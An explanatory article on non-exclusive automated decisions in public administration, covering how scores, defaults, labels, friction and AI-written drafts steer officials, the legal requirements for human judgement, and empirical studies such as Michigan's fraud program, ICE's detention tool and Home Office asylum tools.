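# Non-exclusive automated decisions in public administration: how systems steer officials and what the law requires of human judgement

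## What is a non-exclusive automated decision?

A non-exclusive automated decision is a decision by a public body in which software provides an output, such as a score, ranking, recommendation or draft, but an official must still exercise judgement and make the decision. The name comes from Italian administrative courts, whose non-exclusivity principle forbids authorities from basing a decision that affects a person solely on an automated process. The more common term, "automated administrative decision", is broader. Ferrari Zumbini's *Automated Administrative Decisions and Comparative Studies* (2026) applies it to any decision that an authority makes with algorithms or artificial intelligence, with or without an official.

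Suppose a benefits officer opens the file of a claimant who cleans offices part-time, with hours that change from week to week. The file has a red label across the top: "high risk: suspend payment". A program produced the label overnight by comparing the weekly earnings the claimant declared with the wages her employer reports each quarter. The officer must press "confirm" or "reject". Confirming stops the payment that day, while rejecting lets it continue but requires him to type a reason first.

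### The decision and the power to take it

The Council of Europe's *Recommendation No. R (80) 2* (1980), a set of principles for national administrations, defines an administrative act as an individual measure or decision, taken in the exercise of public power, that directly affects someone's rights, liberties or interests. Stopping the cleaner's payment clearly meets this definition, but the red label alone does not, as long as nothing happens to her until the officer acts. The boundary is less clear when software issues rejections automatically. Ferrari Zumbini's *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* (2026), which compares European countries, China and the United States, records a continuing debate over whether these rejections are final decisions, open to immediate appeal, or steps towards the official's later measure.

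The statute gives the power to suspend to a named authority, and the officer exercises it on that authority's behalf. The program has no power. Ferrari Zumbini finds that the legal systems agree in holding the head of the office or the delegated official responsible for an algorithmic decision as if he had made it himself, and in treating a fault in the algorithm like any other administrative error, for which a court may annul the decision or award compensation.

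How much the officer has to decide depends on the kind of power. Suppose one clause of the benefits statute requires the authority to end payment when a claimant's savings pass a fixed limit. This is a bound power, meaning that only one outcome is lawful once the authority has established the facts. A second clause allows the authority to suspend payment while it looks into a doubt about earnings. This is a discretionary power, which the Council of Europe defines as one that leaves an authority some latitude to choose the decision it finds most appropriate from several lawful ones. The glossary entry *Discretionary power (Administrative)* by ACA-Europe, the association of Europe's highest administrative courts, includes the choice of whether to act at all. So under the second clause the officer could suspend the payment, keep paying and ask for payslips, or leave the matter alone.

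The red label combines an estimate of probability ("high risk") with a choice among lawful options ("suspend payment"). The estimate does not by itself justify the choice. A high score would not satisfy the savings clause either, because that clause depends on what the claimant actually has in the bank.

German law broadly treats bound powers, which leave the official no choice of outcome, as suitable for automation. According to *Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026), the general statute on administrative procedure permits full automation only where the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation", meaning latitude in judging whether a loosely worded condition is met. An official exercising a bound power must still establish the facts, which is often the hard part in a welfare office. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues,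 2026) examines Avola, a program that encodes the legal conditions for welfare benefits and that caseworkers in a Dutch city use when they assess eligibility. According to the city's public register of algorithms, the caseworker makes the final decision. The researchers worked through a hypothetical failure in which Avola uses out-of-date personal data and the caseworker, who trusts a tool that simply "implements the law", misses the error and refuses a benefit to someone entitled to it.

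### Human, hybrid and solely automated decisions

Ferrari Zumbini argues that the old division between bound and discretionary acts no longer describes administrative work well enough, and adds a second division between entirely human, entirely automated and hybrid activity. Non-exclusive automated decisions are the hybrid class. When an official uses an AI-generated score to decide whether to grant a social benefit, the decision is hybrid and involves discretion. A speeding fine issued from a camera reading without human involvement is both bound and automated. Some bound procedures remain wholly manual because politicians decided against automation or the office lacks the equipment or training. The hybrid category is older than current AI. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer note that German law has referred to measures issued "with the help of automatic devices" since 1976.

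Officers using the same program can make different classes of decision, depending on how they use its output. Imagine three officers with the cleaner's file. Anna decides from the payslips and bank statements alone, before she looks at the label, so her decision is human. Ben reads the label, finds out which weeks triggered it, rings the employer and then decides, so his decision is hybrid. Carl confirms forty red files before lunch without opening any of them. Although his name is on the decisions, they are in substance solely automated because he has assessed nothing.

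The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, takes this view of officers like Carl. In its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a process becomes equivalent to an automated one if the operator accepts an output primarily because a machine produced it. Some scholars call this "quasi-automation". Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, had already cited earlier work on people who rubber-stamp a prepared decision because they lack time, context or skill. It is a separate legal question whether Carl's click counts as human involvement under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

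A purely causal test gives a different answer. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) call a person a "gate" if the process cannot produce an output without them, and a "switch" if the system runs by default and they can only step in to stop or change it. A person whose sign-off is mandatory is a gate, however routine the sign-off has become. Carl is therefore a gate, because no payment stops until he clicks. If the office changed the program so that payments stopped after two days unless an officer objected, all three officers would become switches. Baum and Laux do not offer this as a test of good oversight, which they think also requires capacity, information and authority. But it shows that a rule requiring only that a human take part is weak, since Carl's click would satisfy it.

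Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a program to identify benefit fraud and assess penalties. The program decided some cases alone, and others went on to an investigator. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), reported on 62,784 cases in which the person penalised had not appealed. Reviewers reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 fraud findings that the program had made alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator.

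The investigators should not get credit for the whole difference, because the cases were not assigned at random and the program may well have passed them a different kind of case. Many of the reversals also concerned people who had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. The 44 percent is more telling here, because staff had handled those cases. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim statement by the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, traced 72 percent of the reversals so far among cases with staff involvement to one practice. The agency had spread a quarter's wages evenly over the quarter, so claimants appeared to have worked in weeks for which they had reported no wages. Someone with irregular hours, like our cleaner, would be likely to be caught this way.

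### Where people can supervise

Ferrari Zumbini identifies three points at which people can supervise an automated process, and a public body may combine them. Before use, people design, test and approve the system. During operation, they monitor it and can intervene. On the output, an official reviews what the system has produced before issuing the decision. (She calls this last one "ex-post" supervision, which can mislead: it comes after the output but before the decision binds anyone.)

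In the benefits office, supervision before use would include testing the program on old files whose true outcome the office knows, and setting the score at which the red label appears. Setting that score involves discretion, though it looks like a technical task. Ferrari Zumbini describes how automation moves discretion to an earlier stage, from the official handling a case to whoever configures the software. Her example is a hospital waiting list, where the authority must decide in advance how much age counts against severity. A low threshold commits the benefits office to treating many claimants with suspicion, and the officer who later sees the red label may never learn that anyone made that choice.

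While the system is in use, a team leader might notice that the number of red labels has doubled since Monday and halt the program until someone has checked the wage data. The officer is responsible for reviewing the output. According to the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), he can override, suspend or disregard it. This review matters most to the cleaner because testing and monitoring mainly affect how the system treats files in general, while the officer can still look at her file.

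Supervision at any of these points is ineffective if the supervisors cannot change anything. The EDPS cites the algorithm that the British exams regulator Ofqual used to standardise school grades in 2020. The algorithm gave about 40 percent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

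### How a screen can tilt the choice

The officer has the power to reject, but several features of his working environment may push him towards "confirm", and the terms for these features need to be distinguished.

A *default* is the outcome that takes effect, or that the form already shows, unless the official changes it. If payments stop at midnight unless someone presses "reject", suspension is the default.

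*Framing* is how a system presents an output, through its label, colour, threshold or order, as distinct from its content. A system can show a 30 percent chance of overpayment as a red "high risk" banner or as a grey note that seven in ten such claims involve no overpayment.

A *nudge* is a feature of the choice setting that predictably shifts choices without forbidding any option or greatly changing the incentives. If officers confirm more often when the "confirm" button is larger and comes first, the layout is a nudge.

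*Friction* is the extra time, explanation or approval that one choice requires and another does not. A participant in de Troya and colleagues' study worried that caseworkers short of time might hesitate to depart from Avola if they had to write a justification for quality-assurance staff to check, but did not report seeing this happen.

*Automation bias* is a person's tendency to give an automated output more weight than the evidence warrants. An officer shows it if he reads payslips showing that the cleaner did nothing wrong but still suspends her payment because the label is red.

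The EDPS uses "automation bias" more loosely, to cover both the system's steering and the official's deference. Limiting the term to deference is more useful to an agency looking for a remedy, because the agency can quickly move a button or remove a text box, but officials may still trust the system out of habit after the redesign.

### Formal authority and decisive judgement

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, "the right to decide", from real authority, "the effective control over decisions". The benefits officer has formal authority because the statute lets him disagree with the program, and the screen has a button for doing so. His judgement is decisive only if his own assessment can change the outcome. For that, he needs access to the weekly payslips, time to read them and some idea of what triggered the label. He must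 also be able to press "reject" without fearing for himself. The EDPS points out that operators may hold back because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it.

An officer can exercise decisive judgement and still agree with the program. If he checks the weekly figures, finds earnings that the claimant concealed and confirms the suspension, he has judged the case, even though his decision matches the label. A high rate of agreement therefore proves little by itself, because it may come from an accurate program and careful officers, or from officers who confirm the label without judging the case. The distinction does not assume that officers judge better than programs, which is a matter for evidence.

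The harder cases lie between Ben and Carl, where officers read the file but interpret it in light of the label. Baum and Laux observe that two people in the same causal role can differ in whether they form their judgement independently of the system or through it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes a similar point about operators who remain responsible for the final decision while the system redistributes their attention and confidence. Two officers who would both honestly report that they had considered the evidence may still interpret it differently. One who starts from the "high risk" label may take uneven payslips as a sign of concealment, while one who starts from the payslips may see only a cleaner with uneven hours.

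When an official has discretionary power, the damage goes beyond a possible factual mistake. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn that civil servants may accept recommendations uncritically and stop exercising the discretion that the law grants them. Nobody then makes the choice that the statute requires, or at least nobody makes it with the claimant's circumstances in view. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) distinguishes apparent from actual human involvement. The claimant would have trouble telling which had occurred, because the letter stopping her payment looks the same in either case, with the officer's name at the bottom. This gap between an official's freedom to disagree and his actual capacity to change the outcome is the central problem of non-exclusive automated decisions.

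## How can a system steer an official who is free to disagree?

A system can steer an official by changing what he believes about a case or how hard it is for him to act on that belief. The red label on the cleaner's file may persuade the benefits officer that she hid earnings. The box in which he must explain a rejection makes it harder for him to act on his opinion of her, but doesn't change that opinion.

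Critics often call both of these nudges. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the word in *Nudge* (2008), reserved it for features that people can avoid with little effort. A large "confirm" button is a nudge in this sense. Ten minutes of compulsory typing is a burden, at least for an officer who has twelve minutes per file, and a screen with no button for a lawful outcome is a restriction. An agency can defend a nudge by pointing out that officers may ignore it, but that defence is weaker for a burden and fails for a restriction.

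### What the official sees first

An official can accept a pre-filled outcome without any effort, and may also read it as the answer his agency wants. Immigration officers in the United States use a similar system. According to NYCLU, the New York affiliate of the American Civil Liberties Union, an officer who disagrees with the software's recommendation to detain someone has to override it manually. A default is a nudge if the official can change it with one click, but requiring a supervisor's approval for the change puts a burden on officials who disagree.

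Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have already seen. An officer who sees a risk score of 80 out of 100 before he opens the file may start from 80 and adjust downwards as he reads, but not far enough. The American detention software produces a flight-risk score as well as a recommendation. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, could not separate the influence of changes to the scores from that of changes to the recommendations, so it is unclear how much the score itself influences officers. A score is a nudge in that it forbids nothing and adds no work, but it fits that category awkwardly because an officer cannot easily avoid the influence of a number he has already seen.

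Labels steer officials by turning an estimate into a category, and setting the threshold between categories is a policy decision. A case just over the threshold gets the same label as one far beyond it. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, once used a program that rated visa applications red, amber or green based on nationality and other factors, according to EIN, a British immigration-law information service. *Automating the hostile environment*, by the campaign group Privacy International, reports that the ministry agreed to withdraw the program in 2020 under threat of litigation. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) reports that a newer British tool flags possible sham marriages with a red or green light, which leaves no way to mark a couple as borderline.

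The order of a queue determines which cases an official sees first, and sometimes which he sees at all. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, finds a precedent in Tang-dynasty China, where palace commissioners who began as messengers gained the authority to put some reports before the emperor and delay others. The emperor could still decide whatever reached him. A ranked list is a nudge if the official may open any file he likes, but a restriction if the program gives him files one at a time. Either way, the person whose case is ranked last has no decision to challenge, because her case is still waiting and nobody has refused it.

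### What the software leaves out

A screen can omit an outcome that the law allows, as the American detention tool did once it stopped recommending release. A mandatory digital template can also limit the reasons an official gives, and this limit is harder to notice.

Disability examiners in the United States must use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT) when they first decide a claim. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, describes how eCAT uses screens and required fields to take examiners through the five-step test in the regulations. The program sets the order in which they consider evidence and the options they see at each stage. It then generates a standard explanation, which becomes the agency's official account of the decision and part of the record that judges review.

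Suppose an examiner wants to rely on lawful reasoning that the template has no field for. She can enter it in a field meant for something else, or drop it. If she drops it, the explanation will not show that she considered it, and a court reading the record cannot tell whether she chose not to use it or the form had no place for it.

Talbert gives one example of a design change that affected the substance of decisions. In version 9.0 of eCAT, the Social Security Administration blocked examiners from using Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00 to direct a determination, but left the regulation unchanged. The agency said it was concerned about inadvertent use, so the block may well have prevented mistakes. Talbert, a data scientist writing an opinion article, does not count claims that came out differently because of the template. He bases his case against eCAT on how the program works, and he considers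 the detention tool a stronger example because there the agency removed an outcome entirely. Still, a missing field restricts an examiner who has no practical way around it, whether or not the template also amounts to a rule that the agency should have made in public.

### Friction, targets and blame

Unequal friction works even on an officer who doesn't trust the software, since he still has to fill in the box. Evidence from policing suggests that paperwork alone can change what officials do. Hausman cites research by Mummolo on the New York City Police Department. After the department began to require additional documentation for street stops, officers made fewer stops and found contraband in a larger share of their searches. The paperwork made the intrusive choice harder and seems to have discouraged stops with weaker grounds. An agency that demands an explanation only from officers who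 reject a recommendation to detain or suspend makes leniency harder instead.

A workload target adds to the effect of friction by limiting the time an officer can spend on each file. An officer who must close 40 files in an eight-hour day has twelve minutes for each. If explaining each rejection of the system's recommendation takes five extra minutes, ten rejections use up the time for four other files. The target therefore favours acceptance, even if it has no explicit connection to the software. Such targets place a real burden on officers who disagree with the system, as does any friction that takes up a substantial share of their day.

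Unequal blame can also discourage officials from disagreeing. An officer who follows a mistaken recommendation can blame the program, while one who overrides a sound recommendation can cite only his own judgement. Some errors are also easier to see than others. If an immigration officer releases someone who then absconds, his superiors are likely to hear about it, but they will rarely learn that a person he detained would have attended every hearing. Direct evidence on how public offices assign this blame is thin. The Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, found in a survey of AI in state and local government that such tools can increase workers' individual responsibility and make their jobs more stressful. That finding is consistent with unequal blame but does not show how common it is.

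### When does overriding pay?

A small model shows how these pressures combine. Suppose an official thinks a recommendation is wrong with probability q. Let L stand for everything he minds about a wrong decision, including a reprimand, a bad conscience and harm to the claimant, and assume L is the same whether he wrongly accepts or wrongly overrides. Let c be the extra effort of overriding rather than accepting.

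If he follows the recommendation, his expected cost is qL. If he overrides it, he will be wrong with probability 1 − q, so his expected cost is (1 − q)L + c. Overriding pays when (1 − q)L + c is less than qL, which rearranges to

q > 1/2 + c/(2L).

With no friction the threshold is 50 percent, so he does whatever he thinks is more likely to be right. If c is 0.4L, the threshold is 70 percent. If his superiors also blame wrong overrides twice as heavily, so that each counts as 2L, the threshold becomes 2/3 + c/(3L), which is 80 percent when c is 0.4L. An official who is 75 percent sure that the program has made a mistake will then follow it anyway.

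| Cost of overriding (c) | Threshold if both errors cost L | Threshold if a wrong override costs 2L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.2L | 60% | 73% |
| 0.4L | 70% | 80% |
| L | 100% | 100% |

The threshold depends on c relative to L, where L is the official's loss, not the claimant's. The cleaner's unpaid rent affects L only to the extent that the officer cares about her or expects a complaint. A short form can therefore have a large effect in an office where officials rarely face consequences for their mistakes.

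The model also shows how many cases the software can decide. If c is 0.4L and blame is equal, an officer who puts the chance that suspension is right between 30 and 70 percent will suspend if the screen recommends suspension and keep paying if it recommends payment, on the same evidence. Labels and anchors change q instead. If a red banner lowers his estimate that the program is wrong from 75 to 65 percent, he falls below the 70 percent threshold for overriding it.

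Friction can also stop an officer from reading the file at all. Suppose he assumes a 10 percent chance that the recommendation is wrong, and reading the file would tell him for certain. Reading lets him avoid a loss of L in one case out of ten, but each override imposes a burden of c. Reading is therefore worthwhile only if its own burden is less than 0.1 × (L − c). That limit is 0.1L when c is zero and 0.06L when c is 0.4L. Officials do not calculate like this, and some will write the explanation out of duty however long it takes. But an office that makes rejection tiresome should expect its staff to open fewer files and reject fewer recommendations.

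### The Home Office's case-prioritising tool

Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) is a Home Office program that picks out immigration cases and recommends what staff might do next. The ministry described it to Britain's information regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, during a dispute over access to documents, and the regulator's *Decision notice* (2024) records what it said. A "business rule" includes or excludes cases based on certain conditions and produces a recommendation. Managers can narrow the results, which appear in order of priority, and a member of staff accepts or rejects each recommendation.

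The system requires officials to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. It also gives them less time to change an acceptance than a rejection. The ministry disclosed these features of the interface after Privacy International had spent a year requesting documents. EIN, citing the Guardian's report on the training documents, adds that officials must also tick boxes to reject a recommendation.

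The Home Office replies that it encourages staff to reject any recommendation they think inappropriate and has no targets for how many they accept or reject. Privacy International points to "punishing targets" and backlogs. Both could be right, since a target for the number of cases handled would discourage rejection without setting a rate of acceptance. The Home Office also says that accepting a recommendation has no effect until staff enter the action in the main casework system. This does give officials another chance to reconsider, and it means that accepting also takes work. In the model, c is the difference in effort between accepting and rejecting, and its size is unknown without timings for both.

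The Home Office and Privacy International also disagree about what IPIC recommends. The Home Office told the regulator that the tool only helps decide which case a caseworker should take forward, and that it makes no recommendations on removal directions or bail conditions. Privacy International says the training materials refer to recommendations on bail conditions, deportations and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, the residence scheme for European citizens after Brexit. The regulator accepted the Home Office's account when it ruled that the ministry could withhold documents, but that ruling did not require it to study how officials behave.

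In August 2025 Privacy International complained to the same regulator about IPIC and a second tool, which reviews electronic monitoring. Its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* argues that "design nudges" and unclear guidance lead caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. In a supporting statement that Privacy International published, an organisation with clients affected by the tools says that officials sometimes accept IPIC's recommendations without giving reasons. The interface would allow this. If officials are short of time, "design nudge" understates the pressure that the explanation requirement puts on them. The disclosed documents are good evidence that accepting a recommendation takes less effort than rejecting one. Measuring how much this changes decisions would require acceptance rates from before and after a change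 in the design.

### The detention tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that detains migrants, has used its Risk Classification Assessment since 2013, according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. The software used a person's history to assess flight risk and danger to the public. The Intercept (2020) lists its four original outputs: detention without bond, detention with possible release on bond, outright release, or referral to a supervisor.

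On 5 June 2017 ICE removed release from the list of recommendations the tool could make. An agency statement in Quartz's *US border agents hacked their “risk assessment” system to recommend detention* said the change was meant to bring ICE's processes into line with President Trump's executive order on immigration enforcement. According to an ICE spokesman, the tool could still make recommendations on bond and pass the final decision to an officer, so some news reports exaggerated slightly when they concluded that it now recommended detention every time. Hausman found that ICE also cut the frequency of referrals to a supervisor by two-thirds, and that the tool began to recommend detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

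Hausman compared decisions about people whom ICE arrested shortly before and shortly after the date. The two groups should have been much alike, so a sudden change in outcomes suggests that the software caused it. The share of people released, outright or on bond, fell from around 10 percent to around 5 percent. The tool was now recommending detention for people whose release it would once have recommended. Officers could still override a recommendation to detain, but they did so only slightly more often than before. Supervisors offset this small increase by overruling more of the officers' releases.

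Before the change, officers overrode well over half of the software's recommendations to release, but almost none of its recommendations to detain. Hausman suggests that this may be because the officers lack independence, since they answer to supervisors and judges setting bail do not. Officers would also behave this way if they were blamed more for wrongly releasing people than for wrongly detaining them. A recommendation to release may have protected a cautious officer from blame for a choice he would otherwise have avoided, and he lost that protection after June 2017.

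ICE changed several things at once, so the halving cannot be attributed to the missing option alone. Comparing releases before and after the date of the change separates the software's effect from gradual shifts in policy, but not from the effects of anything else that changed that day. There is still strong evidence that ICE cut releases by reprogramming a recommendation, without taking away any officer's power to release. According to The Intercept, lawyers who later sued over detention in New York argued that more of the people arrested after 2017 met the field office's stated criteria for release, so the share released should have risen if the office had been judging each person by those criteria.

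### Drafts as defaults

Generative AI can write the text an official works from, even when it does not propose an outcome. The Home Office now uses two such tools in asylum cases. One summarises the transcript of the applicant's interview, and the other searches country policy documents and summarises what it finds. Both run on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The search tool went into full use in July 2025 and the summary tool in April 2026, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing by the digital rights campaign group Open Rights Group.

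Alex Norris, the minister responsible, told Parliament in April 2026 that the summary tool is only an aid and that caseworkers cannot use it to decide a claim. He presented this as keeping a "human in the loop" (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). But a summary affects what the caseworker knows when she decides. Suppose an applicant mentions, late in a long interview, that the police unit looking for him had already arrested his cousin, and the summary leaves this out. The caseworker can correct a wrong sentence if she spots it, but she cannot disagree with an omission unless she goes back to the transcript, and nothing on the screen gives her a reason to. Open Rights Group adds that applicants cannot see or correct the summaries of their own interviews.

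Niu argues that officials come to depend on drafts when approving a polished text takes less effort than reconstructing the record behind it. The Home Office's pilots give some idea of the difference. In another parliamentary answer, Norris reported that caseworkers using the summary tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32 percent. That implies roughly 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. At 49 minutes, caseworkers were probably doing more than skimming a summary, but anyone who read the whole transcript as carefully as before would save no time. The search tool saved 37 minutes per case, mostly while caseworkers were writing the decision.

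The comparison covered 334 cases with the summary tool and only 95 without it, according to a further ministerial answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. Technical specialists also checked every summary for accuracy during the pilot. Open Rights Group reports that 9 percent of the summaries were too flawed to use and that 23 percent of caseworkers lacked full confidence in the tool's output. It also reports that the Home Office does not require caseworkers to check the output against the original. If specialists do not check the summaries in ordinary use, some flawed ones will reach the people deciding claims.

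A draft of this kind is a nudge as long as the caseworker has the transcript and enough time to read it. If managers began setting targets that assumed a review takes 49 minutes, reading everything would make those targets harder to meet.

### The case for defaults

An agency cannot avoid steering its officials altogether, because every form has a first option and every queue has an order, but it can try to steer them well. Without a common starting point, a claimant's result may depend on which officer opens the file. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports from a randomised trial that generative AI may reduce the variation between adjudicators.

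Assistance can also improve accuracy. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that, in a randomised trial, a chatbot improved the accuracy of caseworkers on American benefit programmes by an average of 40 percent, with the largest gains in the hardest cases. However, the chatbot answered caseworkers' questions and did not fill in their decisions, so the result supports good reference tools more directly than defaults. Speed also matters, because applicants wait while asylum staff work on transcripts and research policy. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) explains that staff spend a substantial amount of time on these tasks.

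Friction on overrides could even improve decisions when officials are overconfident. They might, for example, be right only half the time when they feel 70 percent sure the program is wrong. Friction that deterred them from overriding unless they felt at least 70 percent sure would then correct their error almost exactly. Hausman notes research on criminal bail in which judges set high bonds, or refused bond, despite a low predicted risk, particularly when the defendant was Black. Stronger pressure to follow the recommendation could have helped those defendants.

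Steering officials towards a recommendation helps only if the recommendation is better than the judgement it displaces. A faulty default can repeat the same mistake in every office that uses it, far beyond the files that one careless officer handles. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, consistently made the mistake of spreading each claimant's quarterly wages evenly across the weeks.

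## How far do officials follow automated advice?

How often officials override automated advice varies widely. Clerks in Polish job centres overrode less than 1 percent of the computer's results, while 95 percent of the Dutch civil servants in one experiment went against an algorithm's score. Neither figure alone measures automation bias, because the Polish clerks may often have agreed with the computer and the Dutch civil servants could see a good reason to disagree with the algorithm.

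Researchers can isolate the effect of advice by keeping the advice the same and changing who supposedly gave it, or by keeping the case the same and changing the advice. Experiments of both kinds have mostly found less deference than critics of automation fear. Records from working offices are harder to interpret, but they show how officials act when they are busy and closely supervised, conditions that the experiments mostly leave out.

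### Advice from a machine and from a person

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands to see whether people follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert. Participants played members of a secondary school's board who could keep only two of three teachers after a trial year. For each teacher they saw a short written assessment by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that the score came from a machine-learning algorithm, and told the rest that it came from consultants. Both groups read that the score was 95 percent accurate.

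The three teachers scored 4, 6 and 8, and the teacher who scored 4 never had the poor written assessment. Following the score therefore meant dismissing a teacher with a good or mixed assessment and keeping one with a poor assessment, and few people did so.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
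| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The differences among citizens are small enough to be due to chance, even with the two samples combined (11.1 against 10.5 percent). Civil servants, the group most like real administrators, followed the algorithm less than identical human advice, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. So no group reliably followed the algorithm more than the human advice.

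The timing of the third experiment probably affected its results. In January 2021 the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used a self-learning algorithm, with nationality among its inputs, to pick out claims for checking, and had wrongly accused many families of fraud. The survey went out a few weeks later, and a third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9 percent followed the algorithm and 8.8 percent the consultants, a difference that could easily be chance. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that the civil servants were reacting to the scandal rather than showing a settled distrust of algorithms. That is plausible, though people who follow news about government algorithms may be more sceptical of them anyway.

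The experiments test automation bias as a preference for machines over people, so they measure how much participants trust an algorithm relative to an expert. They cannot detect a participant who trusts any number too much, whoever produced it. It is also unclear whether following the score was a mistake, since a participant who took the 95 percent figure literally had a reason to dismiss the teacher with the score of 4.

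The design also made disagreement easy. Participants saw the score and the written assessment side by side in one table, with no outcome filled in and no extra work for either choice. The benefits officer with the red label, by contrast, has to open a file to find the contrary evidence and then type a reason for acting on it. The Dutch results are reassuring about officials who already have good evidence against the automated advice, but they don't show how many officials would look for that evidence.

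### Changing the score

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, varied the advice in real decisions. For 19,545 applications to a highly selective American university in the 2022 admissions cycle, two models each predicted the applicant's chance of admission and converted it to a score from 1 to 10. One model was trained on an extra year of past admissions. The two were about equally accurate but gave different scores to 73 percent of applicants. The researchers chose at random which score admissions officers saw. This let them test the effect of a more or less favourable score without giving anyone a score from a model they knew to be inferior.

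Among applicants whose two scores differed, the university admitted 4.4 percent when officers saw the higher score and 4.0 percent when they saw the lower one. That difference could be due to chance. If officers relied heavily on the score, the difference should have grown as the gap between the two scores widened, but it did not grow consistently.

Lee and colleagues conclude that they can rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. One point sounds small, but when only 4 percent of applicants are admitted, it would raise an applicant's chance by a quarter. In 45 percent of the disagreements, the two scores were only one step apart, and a sensible reader might treat a 6 and a 7 as the same. The experiment is good evidence that the score did not determine decisions, but weaker evidence that it had no influence.

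Admissions officers are comparable to officials with discretionary power because they weigh essays, recommendation letters and the university's priorities, and no single answer is correct. But they are a poor comparison for officials whose software recommends an outcome, since the university presented its score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, and no applicant advanced or dropped out because of it. Every officer in the experiment saw some score, so the results cannot show whether having a score at all changed who got in.

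Lee and colleagues report that in a randomised trial in an American criminal court, giving judges a risk score for defendants awaiting trial had little overall effect on the judges' decisions.

### What officials already know

People who can do a task themselves need advice less. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, where the US Army trains officers, with 702 young, university-educated members of the public from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation, which was sometimes wrong, from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

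In the easier rounds, the picture showed enough to find the right answer. The public switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0 percent of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right, and the cadets did so in 3.9 percent. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 18 percent for the public and 8 percent for the cadets, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI.

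Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the gap. But the cadets also identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, while the public identified 52 percent, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after adjustment for practice scores, but the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and an academy selects its students as well as training them. The comparison therefore cannot show that a training course would make benefits officers harder to mislead.

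Cadets in the study changed their answers about as often after advice from the AI as after advice from the human analyst (6.5 and 6.1 percent), but nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. If officials respond in the same way, what an agency tells them about how its software was tested affects whether they follow the advice more than the fact that it comes from software.

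Kahn and colleagues also report that the public rejected correct AI advice in 45 percent of rounds and the cadets in 44 percent. These figures are a doubtful measure of distrust, because the study counts people as following advice only if they switched their answer and, judging by the totals, seems to include every easier round with AI advice. A cadet who was right from the start, and whose answer the AI confirmed, would then be counted as rejecting the advice.

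For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) interviewed 13 practitioners in children's services in Britain and the United States about software that flags children at risk. Nine combined the tool's output with their own judgement, five ignored it and one deferred to it, with two people falling into two groups. Snow calls the first approach "artificing", after the economist Herbert Simon's "satisficing", which means settling for a decision that is good enough. One of the nine said that a high score on a case she had meant to close "makes me think again a little bit about it".

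Practitioners who combined the tool with their own judgement usually knew where its data came from and what it predicted, and several had been able to suggest improvements. Those who ignored it tended to know little about it, and some had mistaken beliefs about it, such as that it could not use case notes. Bad experiences also contributed. One practitioner visited a school to discuss a child whom the tool had flagged as high risk, and learned that the child had died.

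These links could run in either direction, because someone who dislikes a tool has little reason to learn how it works. Blending is also not always a sign of good judgement. Some practitioners were comfortable with the software because it usually confirmed what they already thought, so it gave them little of a second opinion. Seven of the nine also showed signs of bias when Snow gave them imaginary cases.

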